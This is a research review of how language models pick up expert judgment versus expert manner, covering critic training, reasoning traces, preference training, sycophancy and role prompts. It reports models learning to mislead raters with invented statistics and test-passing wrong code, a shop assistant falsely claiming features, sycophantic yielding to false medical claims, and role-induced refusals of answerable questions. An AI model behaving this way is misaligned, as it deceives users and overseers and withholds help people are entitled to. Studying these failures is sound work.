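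Much of the critic's value came from its access to material hidden from the learner, such as the reference solution and the marking criteria. Without this material, success in customer service fell by 7.5 points on average. Replacing the critic's detailed instructions with brief ones lowered scores by less than 3 points. Gemma 4 31B even improved when trained on its own critiques, by 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 in shopping. The judgment in a critique can therefore come from an answer key rather than greater skill. Many professional decisions have no answer key, so the critic would have to supply the judgment itself.

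Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller learners to copy Gemma 4 31B's own runs. In customer service this helped all three, and two of them did slightly better than with critiques. In shopping, their success rates fell from 24–43% before training to 15–19%, although the model they were copying succeeded 53% of the time. The learners tended to keep searching for products until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. They had picked up the stronger model's way of exploring without learning when to stop. Verma's search agent had the opposite problem and stopped too early.

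### Feedback turned into rewards

Expert comments can also guide training on work that no program can mark. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied two such tasks, with Qwen3-8B writing short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 planning experiments for AI alignment research. Stronger Claude models stood in for the human expert, commenting on and scoring each piece they read. A smaller grader model learned from this feedback and then rewarded the model being trained, so the expert had to read far fewer pieces.

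Ye and Benton measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

> share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The expert gave all three scores. Training the writer directly on the expert's scores produced the best score, raising the stories by 39 points and the plans by 18. Recovering 35% of the gap for stories would therefore mean a gain of about 14 points.

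Putting the feedback into the grader's prompt, as examples or marking instructions, recovered at most about 35% of the gap on either task. For the plans, this was no better than giving the grader no feedback, which recovered 39%. Fine-tuning the grader worked much better. For the stories, it recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert reviews than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. For the plans, it recovered the whole gap with ten times fewer.

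The comments were more useful than the scores. When the grader had learned only from scores, further training against it began to make the stories worse, in the expert's opinion, within 200 steps of every update. A grader that learned from the comments remained useful for much longer, and adding the scores made no difference to how well it did. A comment can identify whether the plot or the prose was at fault, which a low score doesn't show.

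However, the expert's approval was the only measure of quality. If the expert admires a story for poor reasons, the writer can recover the entire gap by learning those reasons. The results show that words convey an expert's preferences efficiently, but this conveys judgment only if the preferences are sound. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

### Reasoning traces: structure or content

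The fullest record of a decision would include the reasoning behind it. Developers often train models on reasoning traces, the text in which a stronger model works through a problem before answering. If models can learn judgment from these traces, it should matter whether the reasoning is correct. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how much it matters.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 traces, which they damaged in various ways. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

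| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

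Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Shuffling the steps eliminated the whole gain, although the steps themselves were unchanged. But their figures suggest that content may matter more than they conclude. Wrong answers reduced the 9.6-point gain from training by 3.2 points, or a third, and random digits throughout left the model almost unable to do mathematics.

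Training on damaged traces also produced register without competence. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model used words such as "Alternatively" 45 times as often as before and scored lower. Models trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of their answers with a phrase for checking or reconsidering, although they had not yet written anything to reconsider.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found even less dependence on correct answers. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. In mathematics, models trained only on incorrect traces gained 94.7% as much as models trained on correct ones. The models improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions they were trained on. One gained 21.5 points on those problems, compared with 23.3 when trained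 on correct traces.

Training on problems that a model could already solve also improved its scores on new ones. Yu and colleagues infer that traces mainly teach a model to organise knowledge it already has, which is close to the view that training brings out existing competence. But a trace with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound steps, so their result does not imply that training on irrelevant reasoning would work as well.

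In one artificial setting, models trained on mismatched search traces did better than models trained on correct ones. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces from a standard search algorithm. For some models, they paired each maze with a trace from a different one. Models trained on solutions alone solved 10% of new mazes, those trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained on mismatched traces solved 83.3%. On a type of maze with more open layouts, models trained on mismatched traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct traces.

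Swapping only some of the traces gave worse results than swapping none or all, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent form helps more than correct meaning. They also found that a model trained on correct traces often reached a correct path after invalid reasoning. On the hardest mazes, only about half of its correct paths came with a valid trace. *Position* (2025), from the same research group, reports that fine-tuning existing language models to answer questions also worked better with incorrect traces than with correct ones.

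*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that small models often improved more when trained on model-written reasoning traces with wrong answers than on correct traces written by humans. One likely reason is that the model-written text was closer to what the small models would have produced themselves. An expert's explanation might therefore contain good judgment and still be hard for a model to learn from.

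Other results suggest that content matters. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang in which traces with the right style and wrong answers helped, but traces with correct answers helped more. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning from a stronger model's examples of using websites lowered a learner's success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 250 characters lowered it to 26.8%, though stopping a passage mid-thought damages its structure as well as its content.

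In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested content more directly, with questions that require several facts from supplied passages. The model being trained, Qwen3-8B, first wrote its own traces. Another model then revised them against the passages, making the links between facts explicit and removing unsupported claims.

| Training | Correct on the same kind of question | Correct on a different set of questions |
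|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| Original traces with correct answers | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| Revised traces | 58.4% | 68.6% |

The original traces all ended in correct answers, yet training on them helped the learner less on the same kind of question than training on the answers alone. The learner did best on both sets when trained on the revised traces, by a wide margin on the unfamiliar set. Better content explains only part of that margin, because the method also repaired some failed attempts, selected the versions that best helped the learner reach the answer, and gave the answers extra weight in training.

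The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. In mathematics, a model can redo the arithmetic, so a wrong number in a training trace may do little harm. When a question depends on documents, much of the work is deciding which facts are relevant, and a trace that picks the wrong ones is a bad example to learn from. A pharmacist reading a patient's record is doing work closer to this second kind. However, the question-answering result in *Position* does not fit this explanation.

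"Structure" also covers much of what judgment involves. The order of steps in a trace shows when its writer checked a result, dropped an approach or started again. Scrambling that order hurt the model's performance more than changing most of the numbers did.

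## The view that rewards for approval widen the gap

After a model has learned from experts' words, preference training rewards it for answers that raters like. Raters who can't check the advice have to go by how it sounds, so a model can earn more reward by sounding more expert, or by agreeing more, without being right more often. On this view, preference training widens the gap between register and competence that imitation left.

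### How raters' choices become a reward

Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. The reward model, which stands in for the raters, learns the scores that best fit their choices.

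Suppose raters compare answers about simvastatin, and their choices follow a logistic model in which each answer scores 1 × manner + 0.3 × correctness. If answer A is one unit better than B in manner and one unit worse in correctness, it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 higher, and raters pick the worse advice about 67% of the time. These raters do value correctness, since between two answers in the same manner they would pick the one that is a unit more correct 57% of the time. But they can't see correctness well enough for it to outweigh manner, and more of their ratings would only give a more precise estimate of the same weights.

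Training on this reward can exaggerate the raters' preference. In the formula given earlier for training that holds a model near its starting point, training multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's advantage in reward. If the model starts by giving A and B equally often and β is 0.2, the odds of A rise about 33 times, and the model gives A, the worse answer, 97% of the time, although raters preferred it only two to one. If the model had started by giving A only once in 1,000 answers, the same training would raise that to about 3%.

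Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Optimising for a reward makes an unwanted behaviour more common when it is over-represented among the highest-reward answers. The effect is small where the original model is already confident in its answer.

Their analysis also shows that the reward depends on the average log-odds of raters' preferences, not on which answer a simple majority prefers. For example, raters might compare ten pairs of answers. In nine, 60% prefer the agreeable but wrong answer, and in the tenth the mistake is so plain that 99% reject it. The nine mild preferences add up to 3.6 and the one strong rejection counts for −4.6, so on average the reward favours the correct answers. Even occasional errors that everyone can see therefore help a great deal, and the danger is in subjects where raters never see one.

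### Training models to convince raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human raters. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on human examples, then trained them with rewards.

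For the passages, the reward came from a model of human judgments, either of arguments on this task or of chatbot answers in general. For the programs, the researchers rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. Then 35 freelancers with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Nobody told them whether an output came from before or after the reward training.

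| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Passages, judgments of this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

The share of programs that the student raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Carelessness doesn't explain the raters' errors, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

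Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might defend one option and end up supporting the other. After training, such arguments were consistent and sometimes cited invented statistics that raters found persuasive. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the version from before training, whose error was easy to spot, had passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often.

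Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code of a study that had looked like a direct demonstration of the view. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received fewer than 500 of those tokens during training, too few to determine the answer in some 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model saw none of the passage. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, the model could only learn to be persuasive.

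Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with general preferences. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. During training, accuracy rose from 49%, about the 50% expected from guessing, to 72%. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, and the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, though they found that the original code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

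The passage results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary preference training, but they illustrate a narrower case in which neither the model nor its judge has the facts. A rater who compares two referral letters without the patient's record is in a similar position. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly the experiment supports that claim.

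A model can also learn to mislead when it has the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to truth, tested an assistant that advised customers in a simulated shop. The assistant had information about each product's features, while customers saw only the price. The researchers controlled the assistant's information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, and compared Llama 3 8B before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

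When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the share of answers claiming it was there rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the information was missing, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also tested the model on the same points with multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it had mainly stopped reporting the truth rather than become much more confused about it. A shop assistant that profits from pleasing customers is an extreme case, but it shows that rewards can widen the gap without reducing what a model knows.

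### Telling clients what they want to hear

Agreement wins approval, as confidence does, but disagreeing with people is a basic part of professional work. A pharmacist sometimes has to refuse a customer the medicine they came in for, and a lawyer has to tell some clients that they will lose. A model that gives a firm, well-phrased answer but drops it when the user objects has a professional's register without the judgment.

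*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing human preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Choosing outputs by a reward model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

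OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

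The update's scores on standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried it early liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts when it decided to release the update, just as approval had outweighed expert judgment in training.

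Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are an especially risky source of reward if a conjecture by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia is right. A rater may prefer an agreeable answer out of kindness, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The second cause should be strongest when users rate answers to their own questions. The researchers therefore expect models to be less sycophantic when independent people rate their answers, but they did not test this.

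They did measure how often reward models score agreement above correction. For each question with a mistaken user, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and correction scored higher for the rest. When they generated several answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Preference training therefore increases sycophancy on some questions and reduces it on others.

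### Which stage of training is responsible

If approval were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply at the preference stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three small open models whose developers had published a version from every training stage. Their three tests covered factual answers under pushback, agreement with users' opinions, and social advice, such as whether a model validates someone who has behaved badly.

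Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. For social advice, the base models scored 41 to 53% and the fine-tuned ones 75 to 84%. The largest later increase shown for any model was in agreement with users' opinions, which rose from 82% after preference training to 94% after a further stage that included rewards for checkable results, which don't directly reward flattery.

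These results count against the simple version of the view. But supervised fine-tuning could still pass on the effects of approval indirectly, if the example answers came from people who wrote to please or from assistants that had already learned to. The three models also have at most 8 billion parameters, and none was trained with a reward like the one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

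Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that earlier studies disagreed about the cause partly because they measured two behaviours as one. The first is moving towards a claim included with the question. Every base model they tested did this, and moved more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. The second is dropping an answer when the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers, but every model with later training dropped them more often than its base did, including models given only supervised fine-tuning.

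Simple counts of changed answers also hide how firmly a model held its answer in the first place. Yao and colleagues measure firmness by the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one, and call the amount by which a suggestion shrinks that gap the push:

> gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)
>
> push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. With a push of 1.5, a model that gave its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20% switches, because its gap is 1.1. A model at 80% and 10% has a gap of 2.1 and doesn't switch, although the suggestion moved it just as far. Later training tends to make models firmer, so a finished assistant may switch less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

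### Doctors, patients and pushback

In medical tests, how often a model gives in to a false claim depends heavily on who objects and how. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, using 500 health questions, each paired with a plausible false claim that a physician had verified. Models gave in 2.5% of the time when the user stated the claim in the first message, and 7.0% of the time when the user raised it as a challenge after the model had answered correctly.

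The researchers also changed who the user claimed to be. The odds in this table are the chance of giving in divided by the chance of holding firm. They account for differences between questions and models, so they can't be calculated directly from the rates.

| User who challenged a correct answer | Models gave in | Odds compared with a layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 5.1% | 1 |
| Nurse | 5.8% | 1.23 times |
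| Medical student | 8.2% | 2.19 times |
| Physician | 9.0% | 2.62 times |

Anyone can claim to be a board-certified physician, and the models could not check. Deferring to rank might still be sensible, but the models deferred considerably more to users who said they were medical students than to those who said they were nurses, which is harder to defend as a ranking of expertise.

Grounding, which here meant putting the verified answer in the model's instructions, only partly prevented models from giving in. Without it, the odds of giving in were 4.93 times as high when the claim came with the question, but only 2.30 times as high when it came as a challenge. Even with grounding, models abandoned the right answer in 6.3% of challenges. The type of question affected the rate more than the choice of model did. Across all conditions, models gave in 16.6% of the time on questions about risk factors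 and how common a disease is, and between 1.8% and 5.5% of the time on the other categories.

Invented evidence had opposite effects in the two settings. Citing several fake sources raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1% when the claim came with the question, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when the claim came as a challenge. In the two models whose written reasoning the researchers analysed, a larger share of the reasoning examined the user's evidence when the claim came as a challenge. If a challenge included no evidence, the models could examine only their own answer. In the challenges where more than 40% of the reasoning was about that answer, the models gave in about 77% of the time, though this doesn't show that re-examining the answer caused them to give in.

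Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, studied patients who arrive with a diagnosis of their own. Their paper opens with an elderly man with leukaemia whose AI wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and died.

In their experiment, a simulated patient described one of 1,391 cases and then pressed a mistaken belief for three turns without adding any symptoms. The belief was a close alternative to the right diagnosis, an unrelated disease or a disease the researchers had made up. They did not vary how strongly the patient held it. Nine models made the patient's belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations across all three types, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative. Gemma 3 27B accepted an invented disease half the time.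 GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 never did, but they adopted close alternatives in 15.7% and 10.7% of conversations, respectively.

The patient's way of arguing also made a large difference. Patients who said that their case was rare and that doctors had always dismissed them persuaded the model 43.0% of the time, while the other three kinds of patient averaged between 12.6% and 21.9%. A patient who expressed mild doubt without naming any disease changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Since that patient had suggested no alternative, the model was giving up its own diagnosis rather than adopting the patient's.

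Medical training reduced the problem. When the patient proposed a close alternative, MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with further medical training, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for ordinary Gemma 3. Every model lost accuracy under pressure, and the two commercial models each lost about 12 points on exam-style cases when the patient proposed a close alternative.

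### When yielding is reasonable

A model that changes its mind isn't necessarily being sycophantic. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who sensibly comes to believe a doctor's diagnosis. A physician who corrects a model may likewise know more than the model, or have examined the patient.

How far a listener should move depends on the speaker's reliability and on the listener's own certainty. Suppose there are two possible answers, the speaker names the one the listener thought wrong, and the two make their mistakes independently. Bayes' rule then gives how sure the listener should remain of their original answer:

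| How often the speaker is right | Listener who was 90% sure | Listener who was 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 99% |
| 80% | 69% | 96% |
| 95% | 32% | 84% |

Only the listener who was 90% sure should switch, and only for the most reliable speaker. To separate updating from compliance, an experiment therefore has to keep the claim the same while varying both the speaker's reliability and how firmly the listener held the original answer. A listener who updates reasonably should give up loosely held answers much more often than firm ones.

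In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent commercial models multiple-choice questions with a false claim attached, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the claim more often when its source was described as having a better record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models more often sided with the source. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. These results fit in-context updating better than they fit seeking the user's approval. They don't rule out preference training as a cause, however, because a habit that training rewarded could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

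Yao and colleagues, however, compared answers that models held firmly with answers they held loosely. When a user objected in conversation and named an alternative, most models with later training gave up both about equally often. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, and it is hard to explain as weighing evidence. The same is true of the large effect on diagnoses of doubt expressed without reasons, and of the models that dropped a verified answer included in their own instructions. Models seem to yield in both ways, more often reasonably when a claim arrives with the question and more often out of compliance when the user objects to an answer already given.

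Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also included questions that the models had first got wrong and on which the speaker was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 accepted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Resisting users does not make a model safer to consult if it also rejects correct advice from reliable sources. Instructions not to be sycophantic lowered both kinds of acceptance. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore argues that attempts to reduce sycophancy should also preserve a model's ability to accept a warranted correction.

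## Whether casting a model as an expert changes more than its manner

A model defers more readily to a user who claims to be a physician than to a layperson. Users can also assign a profession to the model itself with a role prompt. Role prompts test the gap between register and competence more cleanly than training does, because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. If a model answers questions about simvastatin correctly more often when told it is a pharmacist, it must already have had the competence and failed to use it without the prompt.

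Results are harder to interpret when a role changes only the vocabulary and layout of a model's answers. Roles may affect only style, or the model may already have been using all its competence because its developer trained it to answer as well as it could. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by also assigning roles that should make the model worse. They need roles that should make no difference, too, because even irrelevant words added to a prompt can change a model's answers.

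### Questions with known answers

Model developers have encouraged role prompts. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Playing Pretend* that Google's guide to Vertex AI lists assigning a role as a best practice, Anthropic's documentation includes "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's suggests "You are a world-class Python developer". The usual reasoning is that text by experts is more often correct, so a model that continues such text should also be correct more often.

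In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam-style questions. Most roles were occupations, and most of the others were relationships such as mother or friend. The researchers told a model either that it was, say, a lawyer or that it was talking to one. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with having no role, and some reduced it. Roles that matched the subject of the question did only slightly better than other roles. The current version of the paper covers models from 2024, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so even the updated results are now mainly of historical interest.

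Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably when they picked whichever role had done best on each question. But picking this way requires the answer key, and it would raise the score even if the roles did nothing useful. If ten models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. When the researchers tried to choose the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing at random.

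Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, began with what a role ought to do. An expert role should at least do no harm, and a detail such as a name should make no difference. They tested nine open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on 27 tasks that cover factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with 21,575 questions in all. Their two main measures were:

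> expertise advantage = score with the expert role − score with no role
>
> robustness = the lowest value of the same difference among a set of irrelevant roles

The expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B benefited most, improving on 37% of the tasks when the role was moderately specialised, such as an expert in ancient history. When the role was even more specialised, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many.

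The researchers also gave models irrelevant details, such as that their name was Gustavo or Fatima, or that their favourite colour was green. These significantly changed performance in 14 to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The robustness measure uses the worst result among 12 names or six colours, so it overstates the effect of a typical detail. But a regression covering all the names and colours also showed a significant average drop. By comparison, accuracy rose by 0.8 points with each step towards a more specialised expert and by 0.2 with each step towards a closer match with the subject.

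Those small gains from specialised roles are some of the best evidence that a role can affect competence, but they may come from information the roles contain about the question. The researchers had a model write each specialised role after reading the question, and some were as narrow as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". A role like that identifies the piece of mathematics the question is about. Recognising what kind of problem a case presents is part of professional judgment, and here the model that wrote the role had already done it. The fixed roles that people wrote for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology", had a positive average effect that was not statistically significant.

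Basil and colleagues used harder questions and commercial models in a study published in December 2025. They took 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry from GPQA Diamond, a test on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%. Skilled people from other fields score 34%, even with unrestricted use of the web. They added 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Six models answered each question 25 times with each prompt: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

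No expert role reliably improved any model's score on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly helped five of the six models. All five expert roles raised the score of the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert raised it by 8.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain, but it improved by 9.8 points on GPQA Diamond when the prompt cast it as a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which is hard to attribute to expertise. Basil and colleagues think both models' gains are probably quirks of the individual models.

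Roles that implied ignorance had a clearer effect. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse when cast as a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. GPT-4o also did worse as the four-year-old. A role can therefore change how often a model is correct, not only its style. But lowering accuracy this way is much easier than raising it. The most likely explanation is that these assistants already use most of what they know without a role, so an expert role adds little.

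This explanation is compatible with the view that training brings out existing competence. Developers had already trained the models in these experiments to follow instructions, and that training may have produced most of the improvement that an expert role could. A role prompt might help a base model more, which has had no such training, but these studies did not test that.

Casting a model as an expert in the wrong field can also make it refuse questions. When Basil and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The model's parameters were the same whatever its role, so its refusals followed the character's limits rather than its own, unlike those of a physicist who sensibly declines a question about law. A user who saw only the refusal could not tell whether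 the model was able to answer.

### When an expert role does harm

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss of accuracy. They tested six models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, with expert descriptions of different lengths. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest.

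They also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks in which another model grades each answer out of ten. With long expert descriptions, scores rose in five of the eight categories and fell in the other three.

| Category | Change with a matching expert role |
|---|---|
| Extracting information from a text | +0.65 |
| Science and technology | +0.60 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 |
| Writing, role-play | Rose |
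| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Two of their examples show how a role can help with one task and hurt with another. Qwen wrote a better email to a supervisor when it had a writer's role, because it added a subject line and listed the points on which it wanted feedback. Without a role, Mistral 7B correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, since only a double one falls short. With a mathematics expert's role, it counted nine rolls that fall short, and its grade dropped from 9 to 1.5.

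Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by when a model learned each ability. On their account, factual knowledge comes from pre-training, while tone, format and refusals come from later training, and a role prompt strengthens the later habits but weakens recall. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, but their categories are not clearly separate. They attribute the gain in reasoning to better structure and the loss in mathematics to worse logic, although both kinds of task require correct steps.

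Another comparison suggests that the expert identity itself sometimes makes no difference. Two of the models had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's written reasoning. Every role raised these models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, even when it didn't match the task, such as a writer's role for coding. Hu and colleagues think the models responded to the extra text, which set off the long reasoning they had learned. Comparing an expert role only with no role would have made the gain look like an effect of expertise.

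The "Safety Monitor" role helped most. With it, models refused 70.9% of the attacks in JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to get round a model's safeguards, up from 53.2%. Knowing when to refuse is part of judgment, so this gain goes beyond manner. However, the role amounts to an instruction to watch for harmful requests, and the refusal rate on attacks doesn't show whether models also started refusing harmless requests.

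Hu and colleagues found consistent losses on MMLU, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert roles mostly did no harm, and it is not clear why the results differ. Prompt length may be part of the reason, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues used single sentences, and longer descriptions lowered accuracy more in Hu and colleagues' tests. But even the shortest description in those tests lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so differences between the models and questions probably matter too. In both studies a typical expert role changed accuracy by a few points at most, and a user could not have predicted the direction from the role alone.

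### Depth, clarity and accuracy in advice

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what people want from an expert, such as how worried to be about chest pain and what to do next. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question under four conditions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which condition each came from.

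The simplest expert condition added a sentence such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". The most elaborate used a program to find the roles closest to the question among 38 detailed ones, then had Gemini Flash pick the best. The third used whichever role was closest, and did slightly worse overall.

| Score out of 5 | No role | Simple expert role | Detailed role chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
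| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.780 |
| Correctness on matters that change over time | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.911 |

The detailed role raised depth by 0.285 points and lowered clarity by 0.346, while accuracy fell by 0.049. It made the answers sound more expert and harder to follow, and left them about as accurate as before. The average of the six scores hides these changes because the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, leaving it at 4.33 both with no role and with the detailed role.

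The increase in depth is unsurprising, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology. The simple expert role is a better test, and it produced the same pattern on a smaller scale. Depth rose by 0.185 points, clarity fell by 0.180, and accuracy changed by only 0.002.

The accuracy scores also call for caution because Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, rather than their being matched against a key. Answers with a detailed role were substantially longer, with more caveats and technical terms, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model acting as judge may favour such features. If Claude Haiku 4.5 scored professional prose more leniently, true accuracy may have fallen by more than the table shows.

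Expert roles did help when people asked for advice. On 850 advisory questions, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, the detailed role raised the average score by 0.027 points. On 284 requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, it lowered the average by 0.116. The detailed role raised scores by about 0.06 points in both medicine and psychology, while answers with no role did best in the other four fields.

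More cautious advice about chest pain could be a real improvement in competence, because a doctor has to recognise danger and refer the patient in time. It could also just add warnings that the patient skips. Safety scores rose with the detailed roles but fell slightly with the simple one, so the gain probably came from the instructions in the detailed prompts rather than from casting the model as an expert. A user might get the same benefit by asking directly for warning signs and when to see a doctor.

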